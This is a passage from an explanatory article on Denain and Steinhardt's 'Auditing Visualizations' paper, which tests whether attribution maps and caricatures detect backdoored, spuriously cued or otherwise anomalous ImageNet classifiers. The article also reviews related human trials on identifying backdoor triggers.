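# Denain and Steinhardt's "Auditing Visualizations": a test of whether model visualizations reveal faulty image classifiers

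## The question, the five methods and the models tested

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "goldfish" or "fire engine". Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until most of the labels are right. Someone who inspects a trained network sees only these numbers, so researchers have developed *model visualizations*, pictures computed from a network's internals that are meant to show what it responds to. Denain and Steinhardt's *Auditing Visualizations* (2022), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, tests whether five of these methods give any sign that something is wrong with a classifier. The methods mostly did when the fault also lowered the classifier's accuracy, but were much less reliable when it did not. A revision in May 2023 corrected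 one part of the results.

Classifiers are usually checked by measuring their accuracy on test images that weren't used in training, but two networks with the same accuracy can behave very differently in use. Suppose two networks each label 76 percent of the test images correctly, but someone has planted a rule in one of them that makes it label any photograph with a small checkered square in the corner "goldfish". This rule is a *backdoor*, or trojan, and the square is its trigger. The test images contain no checkered squares, so measuring accuracy doesn't reveal the difference. The same problem can arise without tampering. If most of the horse photographs in the training data carry a photographer's watermark, the network may learn to rely on the watermark. The watermark is then a *spurious cue*, because it accompanies the right label in training but has nothing to do with the horse.

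Visualizations should help here, since they draw on more than the network's outputs. But nobody knows in advance what the network is really doing, so nobody can check whether a visualization is right. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) had this problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* when they tried to compare methods by experiment. If a visualization looks odd, either the network or the method may be at fault, and they could find no experiment that separated the two.

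Denain and Steinhardt get around the problem by using networks whose faults they already know. They run a visualization method on these networks and on normal ones, and check whether the pictures differ. They call this *counterauditing*. It audits a method that is itself used to audit networks. If the method misses a fault that the experimenters planted, a normal-looking picture of another network offers little reassurance that the network is sound.

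### What the five methods compute

The classifiers in the test use ResNet-50, a common design with fifty layers, and were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. Each layer is a step of the computation that takes the numbers from the previous step and produces new ones. The numbers a layer produces for a given image are its activations. Most of the layers are convolutional, which means that their activations form a stack of grids called feature maps, each showing where a pattern appears in the image. A gradient measures how much an output would change if each input changed slightly, and backpropagation computes it by working backward from the output through the layers.

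Four of the five methods are *feature attributions*. Each takes one image and returns a map of which parts mattered to the network's output.

Guided Backpropagation is the oldest of the five methods. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* to get sharper pictures of what excites the upper layers of a network. It changes how backpropagation treats ReLUs, the units that replace negative numbers with zero. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient at any ReLU whose input was negative for the image. Guided Backpropagation also blocks every negative gradient. If gradients of 3, −2 and 5 arrive at three ReLUs, and only the third had a negative input, the ordinary method passes down 3, −2 and 0, while the guided one passes down 3, 0 and 0. Removing evidence against the output at every layer makes the picture crisp, but the result is no longer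 the gradient of the network, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge.

Integrated Gradients starts from a different complaint. A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an image, and the output may be flat there even though the feature in question did all the work. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it levels off at $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero and $x$ gets no credit. Their remedy is to pick a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of evidence (for images, an all-black picture), move in a straight line from the baseline to the image, and add up the gradients along the way. Pixel $i$ then receives

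$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the network's output. In the toy example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral comes to ½, the distance is 2, and $x$ gets a credit of 1, which is the whole change in the output. This holds generally: the credits always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. For a real network, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral.

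Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that the straight line is the only path from baseline to image that guarantees equal credit for inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Others have since derived the same formula from different starting points, though *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of these derivations fixes the path and the type of attribution in advance. The choice of baseline also matters. With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for a black pixel, so that pixel gets no credit however much the network's answer depends on it. The proofs guarantee that the method follows certain rules for assigning credit, but they don't establish whether a person could use the map to find a fault.

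Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work further up the network, at the last convolutional layer. Its feature maps still keep track of position, and they respond to fairly high-level things such as parts of objects. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the score $y^c$ for a class $c$ with respect to each of the $Z$ cells of feature map $A^k$, averages these into a single weight for that map, and adds up the weighted maps:

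$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The final ReLU removes regions that count against the class, which often belong to another object in the picture. The heat map is as coarse as the layer it came from. For ResNet-50 with standard-size images, it has 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels.

A heat map like that can show that "cat" came from the cat and not from the dog next to it, but it cannot show which details of the cat mattered. Guided Backpropagation shows plenty of detail, but its map is nearly the same whether the class is "cat" or "dog". Selvaraju and colleagues therefore combine the two in Guided Grad-CAM, which enlarges the heat map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map. In their example, the result picks out the stripes of a tiger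 cat and leaves out the dog.

The fifth method, the *caricature*, generates a new image instead of marking up the old one. Write $a_\ell(x)$ for the activations of layer $\ell$ on image $x$, strung out as one long list of numbers. The caricature of $x$ is

$$c_\ell(x) = \arg\max_z \,\langle a_\ell(z),\, a_\ell(x)\rangle$$

that is, the image $z$ with the largest inner product (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add) between its activations and those of $x$. An optimizer starts from noise, works out how each pixel of $z$ affects that sum, and adjusts the pixels a little at a time. The sum rewards overshooting. If $x$ contains some fur and the layer responds to fur, then an image that excites the same units twice as strongly scores higher than $x$ itself. Hence the name: the picture exaggerates what the layer responded to in $x$ and loses whatever the layer ignored.

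Without other constraints, the search tends to produce fine, high-frequency static that strongly activates the layer but means nothing to a person, because only a tiny fraction of possible images look like anything. Researchers therefore *regularize* the optimization, for example by penalizing high frequencies, or by shifting and rotating the image slightly at each step so that only patterns that still activate the layer after the movement can build up. But part of a caricature's appearance then comes from the regularizer rather than the network.

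Caricatures are a type of *feature visualization*, an image optimized to strongly excite a chosen part of a network. The better-known types use no input image. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, describes how to make an image that excites a single neuron, or a whole channel (one feature map), as strongly as possible. The hope is that the image reveals what that neuron detects in general. The article also shows a neuron that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies, which seems to cast doubt on that hope.

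Denain and Steinhardt did not test pictures of single neurons, whose reliability is a separate question. Their comparison would be awkward to run on such pictures because neuron 12 in one network has no particular counterpart in another network that started from different random weights. There is therefore no obvious pair of pictures to compare. Caricatures avoid this problem because each network uses its own activations, whatever their order, to produce a picture of the same photograph.

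### Earlier tests of attribution maps

Researchers suspected before 2022 that a visualization might have little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a crude but effective check, which was to damage the network and see whether the saliency map changed. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, with random numbers, block by block in 17 stages, starting at the output end. In a second test, on smaller networks, they shuffled the training labels so that a network could only memorize them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

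Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed no change however much of the network was randomized. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. The signs of its attributions were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the bird in the photograph was still visible after several blocks had been. This is because the method's formula multiplies by the input image, and an image's outline shows through when it is multiplied by nearly anything. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, and got images strikingly similar to those from the methods that failed. Researchers still use the weight test on new designs, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does.

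So two of the four attribution methods in the later audit had already failed an easier test. It was easier because a network with random weights gets only about one ImageNet picture in a thousand right, so nobody needs a visualization to reject it.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested more realistic faults. In one experiment they put every bird in the training data against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The resulting network could tell sky from bamboo 97 percent of the time with no animal present, and the attribution maps highlighted the background. Wrong labels were harder to detect with the maps. When the researchers flipped a tenth of the training labels, the map for a mislabelled image looked much the same as the map from a network that had learned the correct label. They also simulated an accidental reset of a network's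 weights, and Guided Backpropagation and its relatives again failed to react to changes in the upper layers. Finally, they tested images from outside the training distribution and found that maps from a network trained on that kind of image and from one that wasn't could look alike.

Adebayo and colleagues then showed maps to 54 people, who played quality testers at a company selling dog-breed classifiers and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each product. The participants rejected most of the faulty networks, mainly because they could see that the labels were wrong. Most noticed that the maps for the network that relied on backgrounds highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but they did not firmly reject it. Its median ratings with three types of map were 2, 2 and 3, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network. They caution that people may rely more on the maps when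 they cannot judge the labels themselves.

In the bird-and-dog experiment, the researchers knew to look at the background. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) makes this objection to the 2020 tests and argues that it is harder to find a cue nobody has yet suspected. Denain and Steinhardt test this harder case by giving no hint in the comparison about what sort of fault to expect. They also address a weakness in the earlier comparisons, which mostly compared one network with one other. Because training involves chance, even two healthy networks produce somewhat different visualizations, and without knowing how different, one cannot tell whether a difference between two visualizations indicates a fault.

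### Twelve normal networks and 24 abnormal ones

Denain and Steinhardt measure that ordinary variation with 12 *reference models*. These are normally trained networks that differ only in the random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. The reference models are compared with 24 *anomalous models*, each of which behaves differently from them in a known way.

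| Anomaly | Models | What differs in training | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 3 | Random noise on the training images | Lower |
| Adversarial training | 6 | Small alterations to the images, computed to cause mistakes | Lower |
| Shape bias | 1 | Altered textures, so that shape is the better guide to the label | Lower |
| Backdoor | 6 | A planted rule that ties a trigger to a chosen wrong answer | Close to normal; wrong when the trigger appears |
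| Spurious cue | 4 | An irrelevant feature that goes with the right label | Close to normal; worse where the cue misleads |
| Missing class | 3 | No images of a class that the test includes | Close to normal; fails on the missing class |
| Blurred faces | 1 | Blurring over the faces of people in the photographs | Close to normal |

A network counts as anomalous in this test if it differs from the reference models in a way the experimenters know about, even if the difference is useful. Engineers use randomized smoothing and adversarial training to make a network's answers less likely to change when the image is slightly altered, and they accept some loss of accuracy. Shape bias can also be an improvement, since ordinary ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture and can classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Blurring faces protects the privacy of people in the photographs.

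The paper divides the anomalies into *stark* ones, which lower accuracy on the ordinary validation images (the first three rows, ten models), and *subtle* ones, which show mainly on particular inputs (the other 14 models). The subtle anomalies matter most for the original problem, because anyone with labelled test images could spot a large drop in accuracy without visualizations. A missing class is harder to detect from accuracy. Each class makes up a thousandth of ImageNet's validation images, so a network that gets every image of one class wrong loses at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between random seeds.

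### The anomaly score

Someone, or something, has to judge whether two visualizations look different. Denain and Steinhardt use LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a standard measure of how different two images look. Comparing pixels directly would work badly here, because moving a pattern slightly to the left changes a great many pixels and hardly changes the picture. LPIPS instead feeds both images, $u$ and $v$, through a separate network that has already learned to recognize images, and compares the activations:

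$$d(u,v) = \sum_\ell \frac{1}{H_\ell W_\ell}\sum_{h,w}\big\| s_\ell \odot (\hat u^\ell_{hw} - \hat v^\ell_{hw})\big\|^2$$

Here $\hat u^\ell_{hw}$ is the vector of activations at position $(h,w)$ in layer $\ell$, rescaled to unit length, and $H_\ell$ and $W_\ell$ are the height and width of the layer's grid. The factors $s_\ell$ weight the channels, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. LPIPS comes with these factors already fitted to people's judgments of which of two altered images looked closer to an original. A larger LPIPS value means a bigger difference, even though the name contains the word "similarity".

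The *anomaly score* compares two averages of this distance. Take one image $x$ and one visualization method, and write $\phi_f(x)$ for the picture that the method produces from model $f$. With reference models $g_1, \dots, g_n$, the score of $f$ on $x$ is

$$S(f, x) = \frac{\text{average over } i \text{ of } d(\phi_f(x), \phi_{g_i}(x))}{\text{average over pairs } i<j \text{ of } d(\phi_{g_i}(x), \phi_{g_j}(x))}$$

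As an invented example, suppose that three reference models' visualizations of a photograph lie 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24 apart, an average of 0.22. A suspect model's visualization lies 0.30, 0.33 and 0.36 from those three, an average of 0.33. The score is 0.33 / 0.22 = 1.5, so the suspect's visualization is on average 1.5 times as far from the reference visualizations as they are from one another. A score near 1 would mean that it differs from them about as much as they differ among themselves. The division is needed because a distance of 0.33 can't be interpreted by itself. If the reference visualizations were also 0.33 apart on average, the same suspect would score exactly 1.

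This standard is fairly easy to meet, because a method does well if a faulty network's pictures differ from a normal network's by more than chance would explain, even if a person couldn't work out the fault from them. LPIPS also only approximates human vision, so it might miss a small, telling detail that an expert would catch, or pick up a faint overall change that nobody would notice.

Denain and Steinhardt use the score for two tasks. The first is *detection*, telling whether a model is anomalous, for which they sampled 50 images from ImageNet. The second is *localization*, identifying the whole images, rather than regions within an image, on which an anomalous model behaves abnormally. For this task, they gave each anomalous model its own sets of normal and abnormal images. For a backdoored network, the abnormal images are the ones that contain the trigger, and a useful method should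 give them higher scores than the normal images.

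## What the controlled experiment found, and what was corrected

### Detection on ordinary photographs

For the detection task, Denain and Steinhardt averaged each model's anomaly score over the 50 photographs. For caricatures, they also averaged over seven layers in different parts of the network. A method detects a model if the model's average score is higher than the average scores of all 12 reference models. The table shows how many models each method detected.

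| Anomaly | Models | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shape bias | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial training, limit on each pixel | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Adversarial training, limit on the total change | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **All stark anomalies** | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
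| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spurious cue | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missing class | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All subtle anomalies** | 14 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

The methods detected almost all of the stark anomalies, some of which are severe. The smoothed networks, for example, label at most 40 percent of the ordinary validation images correctly, and the shape-biased one about 60 percent. Three methods missed the same network, which was adversarially trained with the smallest alterations. The limit on their size was 500 times smaller than the largest in its group. This network's accuracy may hardly have dropped, since *Auditing Visualizations* reports a noticeable drop for most of the adversarially trained networks but not all.

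The best method detected half of the 14 models with subtle anomalies. Caricatures detected every backdoored network but only one of the four that had learned a spurious cue, while Integrated Gradients did nearly the reverse. Together, these two methods detected ten of the 14. None of the five methods detected the other four, which were the three networks with a missing class and the one trained on blurred faces.

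The spurious cue was the number of the correct class, printed in the bottom right corner of the image. The four networks saw it on 10, 30, 50 or 100 percent of their training images. The 100 percent network lost a lot of accuracy on ordinary photographs, which carry no number, so its anomaly is fairly stark despite being called "subtle". It is probably the one spurious-cue network that Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and caricatures detected. The other three networks lost almost no accuracy, but Integrated Gradients still detected all of them. This is the experiment's clearest case of a visualization detecting an anomaly that a simple accuracy check would have missed.

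These counts are small, with one network representing blurred faces and three representing missing classes. A method with no ability to detect faults would still detect about one of the 14 subtle models by chance, because a suspect network that was no different from the 12 normal ones would have about a 1 in 13 chance of scoring higher than all of them. A difference of one or two models between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

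The ranking also depends on which network LPIPS uses to compare the pictures. The main results use AlexNet, an early image classifier, because earlier work had found that it matched human judgments best. Denain and Steinhardt repeated the analysis with two others, VGG and SqueezeNet. Guided Backpropagation detected six subtle models with AlexNet, four with VGG and nine with SqueezeNet. Its count for backdoors alone was four with AlexNet, one with VGG and five with SqueezeNet. With VGG or SqueezeNet, it also detected one of the three models with a missing class. Grad-CAM detected four subtle models with each network, while caricatures detected seven with AlexNet, six with VGG and seven with SqueezeNet. Because Guided Backpropagation overtook caricatures with SqueezeNet, the results don't establish that caricatures are the best detector. With all three networks, the methods still detect nearly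 all the stark models and no more than half of the subtle ones, except for Guided Backpropagation with SqueezeNet, which detects more than half.

### Localization

For localization, Denain and Steinhardt took 40 normal and 40 abnormal images for each of the 14 subtle models and computed each image's anomaly score. They then calculated the AUROC, the chance that a random abnormal image scores higher than a random normal one. They treat values between 0.4 and 0.6 as close to guessing.

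With 40 images on each side, the AUROC of a useless method has a standard error of about 0.065. Such a method would score outside the 0.4 to 0.6 band about one time in eight, so a single 0.62 or 0.38 is weak evidence of a real effect. A value above 0.7 is much less likely to occur by chance.

The next table gives the corrected results from 2023, with a range where a row covers several networks. The last column covers all seven caricature layers, which are scored separately here.

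| Anomaly | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor (6 models) | 1.00 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.37–0.93 |
| Spurious cue on 10, 30 or 50% of training images (3) | 0.72–0.80 | 0.77–0.85 | 0.53–0.55 | 0.51–0.70 | 0.40–0.57 |
| Spurious cue on all training images (1) | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.39–0.77 |
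| Missing class (3) | 0.43–0.69 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.58–0.81 | 0.40–0.74 | 0.32–0.67 |
| Blurred faces (1) | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.28–0.82 |

All four attribution methods separate images with a backdoor trigger from images without one almost perfectly, even for the network that had the trigger on only 1% of its training images. Caricatures, which detected the backdoored networks well, mostly fail here. They do better only at the last of the seven layers, where the values for the six networks range from 0.69 to 0.93, or from 0.87 to 0.98 with VGG as the comparison network. With AlexNet, the three earliest layers never exceed 0.60. Perhaps the trigger changes little in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, and more in the late layers, which are closer to the network's final label.

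Missing classes are the hardest case. Four attribution methods and seven caricature layers, applied to three networks, give 33 values, and only two are above 0.7. Those two are for Grad-CAM (0.81) and Guided Grad-CAM (0.74) on the network trained without Welsh springer spaniels. Denain and Steinhardt chose a dog breed because they expected it to be harder to detect than the other two missing classes, backpack and academic gown, since ImageNet has so many other dogs.

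For the spurious cue, the AUROC of Integrated Gradients falls from 0.85 when 50 percent of the training images contain the cue to 0.42 when all of them do, and that of Guided Backpropagation falls from 0.80 to 0.69. This is surprising because the network trained with the cue on every image relies on it most, so one would expect it to be the easiest case. A likely explanation is that this network was never trained on an image without a number in the corner, so it behaves abnormally on the "normal" images too, and both sets get high scores. AUROC measures only the difference between the sets, so it can be low even when the method detects the abnormal behavior.

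Denain and Steinhardt report that 54 percent of AUROC values fall between 0.4 and 0.6. That figure mostly reflects caricatures, which supply seven of the 11 values for each network. In the published table, about two thirds of the caricature values fall in that range, compared with about a quarter of the attribution values. When the backdoors are excluded, the attribution share rises to nearly half.

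### The correction of May 2023

*Auditing Visualizations* appeared on June 27, 2022, and a second version, marked "Fixed backdoor localization results", replaced it on May 29, 2023. In the first version, the AUROC values for backdoors were near 0.5 for both the attribution methods and caricatures, and 76 percent of all values fell in the band around chance. In the second, the attribution methods scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on backdoors, and the share in the band fell to 54 percent. That drop of 22 percentage points represents about 34 of the 154 values, and most of it comes from the 24 values for the four attribution methods on the six backdoored networks.

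The two releases of the paper's data give a hint about what went wrong. Each has three files, which together contain the trained networks, the test images, and the visualizations and scores. One 3.4-gigabyte file has the same checksum in both releases. A checksum is a code computed from a file's contents, and it almost certainly changes if the contents do. The file is about the size expected for the weights of 36 ResNet-50 networks. The other two files changed. If the second release belongs to the correction, the networks stayed the same and the mistake was in the test images or in what the researchers computed from them.

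The abstract changed with the results. In 2022, *Auditing Visualizations* stated that the methods "generally fail to distinguish the inputs that induce anomalous behavior" and gave images with a backdoor trigger as its example. In 2023, it stated that they "often fail to recognize" such inputs and gave images with a spurious cue instead. The new example fits Grad-CAM and caricatures, which fail on the spurious cue, better than it fits Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, which score above 0.7 for three of the four networks. A missing class would have illustrated the claim better.

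The claim about detection is unchanged, and the claim about localization still holds in a weaker form, since no method localizes all the anomalies. The claim that attribution maps fail to pick out images with a backdoor trigger no longer holds, so anyone who relies on a summary of the 2022 version will believe the opposite of the corrected finding.

### How to interpret the successes

Some of what follows is inference from the paper's numbers, beyond what Denain and Steinhardt conclude themselves.

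The 50 photographs in the detection task contain no triggers, so the backdoors were never active. The caricature results in the first table therefore reflect some other difference between the backdoored networks and the normal ones, presumably caused by training on altered and mislabelled images. Two of the six networks had far fewer clean images to learn from, because half of every training batch carried the trigger and the wrong label. This shortage can't be the whole explanation, because caricatures also detected the network trained with only one altered image in a hundred.

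The results for single caricature layers support this reading. The last layer is the best at picking out images with a trigger, but it detects none of the six backdoored networks from ordinary photographs. A middle layer detects five of them, yet its AUROC for the trigger is only between 0.50 and 0.56. Integrated Gradients detects only one backdoored network but localizes the trigger on all six. No method detects the network trained on blurred faces, although all four attribution methods localize its abnormal images fairly well. A method's ability to detect an abnormal network therefore seems largely separate from its ability to identify the inputs on which that network behaves abnormally.

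The near-perfect localization of backdoors also needs careful interpretation, because an attribution map explains one class at a time, and Denain and Steinhardt always used the class that the network itself predicted. Suppose a photograph of a dog contains the trigger. The reference models predict "dog" and the backdoored network predicts "goldfish", so their maps explain different classes. Comparing the maps therefore already draws on the difference in the networks' outputs.

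*TrojanZoo* (2020), an evaluation of backdoor attacks and defences, compared attribution maps of the same images with and without a trigger. In the backdoored network, the maps differed by 8.52 percent for the attacker's chosen class but only 0.63 percent for the original class.

The paper reports no comparison with a test that uses only the labels, which leaves open whether the maps add anything to them. Such a test could give an image a score of 1 if the suspect network's label differs from that of most of the reference models, and 0 otherwise. A backdoored network misclassifies nearly every image with a trigger, so almost all of those images would score 1. If the network's label also differed on one ordinary image in five (an invented figure), the AUROC would be about 0.9, because an image with a trigger would score higher than an ordinary one about four times in five and tie the rest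 of the time.

The attribution methods probably responded to the trigger itself rather than merely repeating the network's labels. Guided Backpropagation produces almost the same map whichever class it explains, yet it scores 1.00 on all six backdoors. A network that never saw a backpack also labels backpacks differently from the reference models, but the maps score close to chance in that case. A comparison with the labels would still be useful. It might show that the maps were unnecessary for detecting backdoors and that they did worse than the labels at detecting missing classes.

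### How to interpret the failures

Denain and Steinhardt argue that their tests are easy, so failing them is more informative than passing them. This argument is largely convincing. The methods had 12 normal networks for comparison, the localization task supplied the images on which the fault appears, and nobody had designed the backdoors to fool a visualization. A method that misses a fault under these conditions is unlikely to do better in an ordinary inspection.

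The detection rule may be even easier to satisfy than it looks. When a reference model is scored, one of the 12 distances averaged in its anomaly score is its distance from itself, which is zero. If the researchers' code follows the formula as written, the reference models score 11/12 on average, or about 0.92, while a new, normal network would score about 1. Every suspect would then start about 9 percent above the networks it has to beat. This advantage wasn't always enough, since four suspects went undetected by every method, but it would mean that the results slightly overstate how well the methods detect faulty models.

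The easy-test argument is weakest for the missing classes. A network trained on the other 999 classes may have learned almost the same features as a normal one. The 50 photographs used for detection probably didn't help, since there is only about a 1 in 20 chance that any of them shows a given missing class. If the network processes the other photographs normally, an accurate visualization should look normal, and it seems unfair to count that as a failure of the method.

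This excuse is less convincing for localization, where the task includes images that the network gets wrong. Even there, a network that has never seen a backpack may respond to the straps and fabric much as a normal network does, but have no label for them. In that case, a caricature of an inner layer would be accurate even if it showed nothing strange. But the network would still fail on every backpack, and someone inspecting it would see no sign of this in the picture. The methods' failure to reveal the fault shows that they can't be relied on to do so, but it doesn't prove that the pictures misrepresent what happens inside the network.

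Denain and Steinhardt say their framework can work with any kind of visualization or data, given a set of reference models and a way to measure distance. This requirement is demanding. In the experiment, the reference models shared the suspect models' architecture and, for the subtle anomalies, their training settings as well. Someone who receives a single network from a stranger has no such set, and would have little reason to use that network if they could train 12 trustworthy copies. If all 12 reference models had learned the same flaw from ImageNet, a suspect model with that flaw would get an ordinary score.

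## Human trials, a processing check and a theorem

In Denain and Steinhardt's experiment, software measured how different two pictures were. A human inspector has the harder job of working out from a picture what is wrong with the network. Several groups have tested how well people do this, mostly with pictures other than caricatures.

### Asking people to find the trigger

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50 and asked 1,000 people to identify the triggers. Four triggers were patches, such as a smiley emoji pasted into the photograph. Four were styles, where a program redrew the whole photograph in a texture such as jaguar fur. The other four were everyday objects. The researchers only relabelled some training images that already contained the object, so that the network learned to call a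 photograph with a fork in it "cicada". The patches and styles changed the label on 82 to 100 percent of test images, and the objects on 31 to 43 percent.

The researchers then used nine methods to generate images from the network. None needed photographs known to contain the trigger, but the researchers supplied the wrong class that each backdoor produced, which a real inspector might not know. Four of the nine methods were feature visualizations. Most of the others produced adversarial patches, images optimized so that pasting them into a photograph changes the network's label to a chosen class.

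Each method had its own group of 100 people, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine. For each backdoor, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. No single method brought average accuracy above 50 percent. The four best methods were two that make adversarial patches with an image generator, one that searches for natural images with a similar effect, and one version of feature visualization applied to the output neuron of the target class.

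Images of inner neurons helped less, even though the researchers had chosen the ten neurons in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the target class, which should have favoured this approach. They suspect that the network recognizes a trigger through a pattern of activity across many neurons, and that pictures of single neurons mostly add distractions.

Whether people could find the backdoor using the output-neuron images also depended largely on how the optimizer represented the picture. In the successful version, a small neural network draws the image. Another version, which builds the image out of waves of different frequencies as the 2017 Distill article does, gave no convincing sign of success. Both versions visualize the same neuron in the same network.

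No method reliably revealed the style triggers. Casper and colleagues also caution that real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, because a backdoor creates an unusually strong link between trigger and label.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to beat the best 2023 score of 49 percent. Jieun Yun and colleagues at UNIST, a South Korean university, set a new record with a modified patch generator. Contestants could also try to identify four additional secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Of the five entrants, only Yun's team and Angus Nicolson at Oxford identified all four. Nicolson's method produces a list of words instead of images, ranked by how strongly each concept pushes the network towards the class.

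Both of these entries compared the backdoored network with a normal one. Nicolson, for example, looked for concepts that affected the backdoored network more than they affected an ordinary ImageNet network. This is the idea behind Denain and Steinhardt's reference models, although Nicolson used one normal network instead of 12. The style triggers remained unsolved.

### Where the trigger is, and which images contain it

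The evidence on attribution maps and backdoors seems contradictory. In Denain and Steinhardt's corrected results, the maps almost perfectly separate images with a trigger from images without one, but two other studies of the same problem report that the maps mostly fail.

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested seven attribution methods on 36 backdoored networks, using images that contained a trigger. They drew a box $B'$ around the area that each map highlighted and compared it with the box $B$ around the real trigger:

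$$\mathrm{IOU} = \frac{\text{area of } B \cap B'}{\text{area of } B \cup B'}$$

A score of 1 means the boxes coincide. They concluded that six of the methods failed to highlight the whole trigger. The exception was LIME, which hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output.

This score can be low even when a map is useful. With a 20-by-20-pixel trigger in the corner of the image, Grad-CAM's average overlap on ResNet-50 was only 0.16. But when Lin and colleagues replaced everything inside Grad-CAM's box with the original pixels, the network returned to the correct label every time. The box had covered the whole trigger and much of the background around it. Grad-CAM's heat map is too coarse to score well on such a small trigger. Even a box the size of a single 32-by-32-pixel cell, containing the whole trigger, would score 400/1,024, or about 0.39.

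Casper and colleagues ran a similar test with 16 attribution methods. They measured the pixelwise correlation between each map and a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. They included an edge detector for comparison, as the 2018 sanity checks had done. Only occlusion, which slides a blank square over the image and records how the output changes, beat the edge detector consistently. Five other methods did modestly better than it on average, but Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not. Casper and colleagues add on the project's website that these results don't necessarily make the methods useless.

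Those three methods all scored at least 0.94 on backdoors in Denain and Steinhardt's test, which checked whether a map of an image with a trigger differs from the reference models' maps of the same image. Lin and Casper tested whether a map points to the trigger. The results are compatible because a map can differ from the reference models' maps while pointing to the wrong place.

For example, Lin and colleagues pasted a yellow square onto a photograph of a harvester, and a backdoored network labelled the result "tench", a kind of fish. The map highlighted the hay instead of the square, so it would score badly on overlap. But it would still stand out as abnormal if normal networks' maps of that photograph all highlighted the harvester.

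The comparison with reference models probably also reduces the effect of the outlines visible in Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation maps. These outlines lower the correlation with the trigger's position, but they appear in the reference models' maps too, so they add little to the difference between networks. The results of Lin and Casper are the better guide for an inspector without reference models.

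### Predicting what a unit responds to

Other trials used non-faulty networks to test a more basic question, whether feature visualizations help people understand what a part of a network responds to. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared these synthetic images with a simple alternative, the photographs that most strongly activate the same feature map. Participants studied a set of reference images and then chose which of two new photographs would also activate the feature map strongly.

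Participants were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 percent with photographs, and they were also faster and more confident with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the chance level of 50 percent. The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 people found a larger gap, 72 versus 91 percent, and no significant difference between experts and laypeople.

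Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how networks handle natural images. That reply is reasonable for ordinary use, but less so for a backdoor, because its trigger may never appear in the available photographs.

Synthetic images are also supposed to show more precisely than photographs what a unit responds to. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so photographs can't easily show which of the two a unit responds to, whereas an optimized image should contain only what activates the unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task to test this. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a single-coloured square covering a different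 part. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more.

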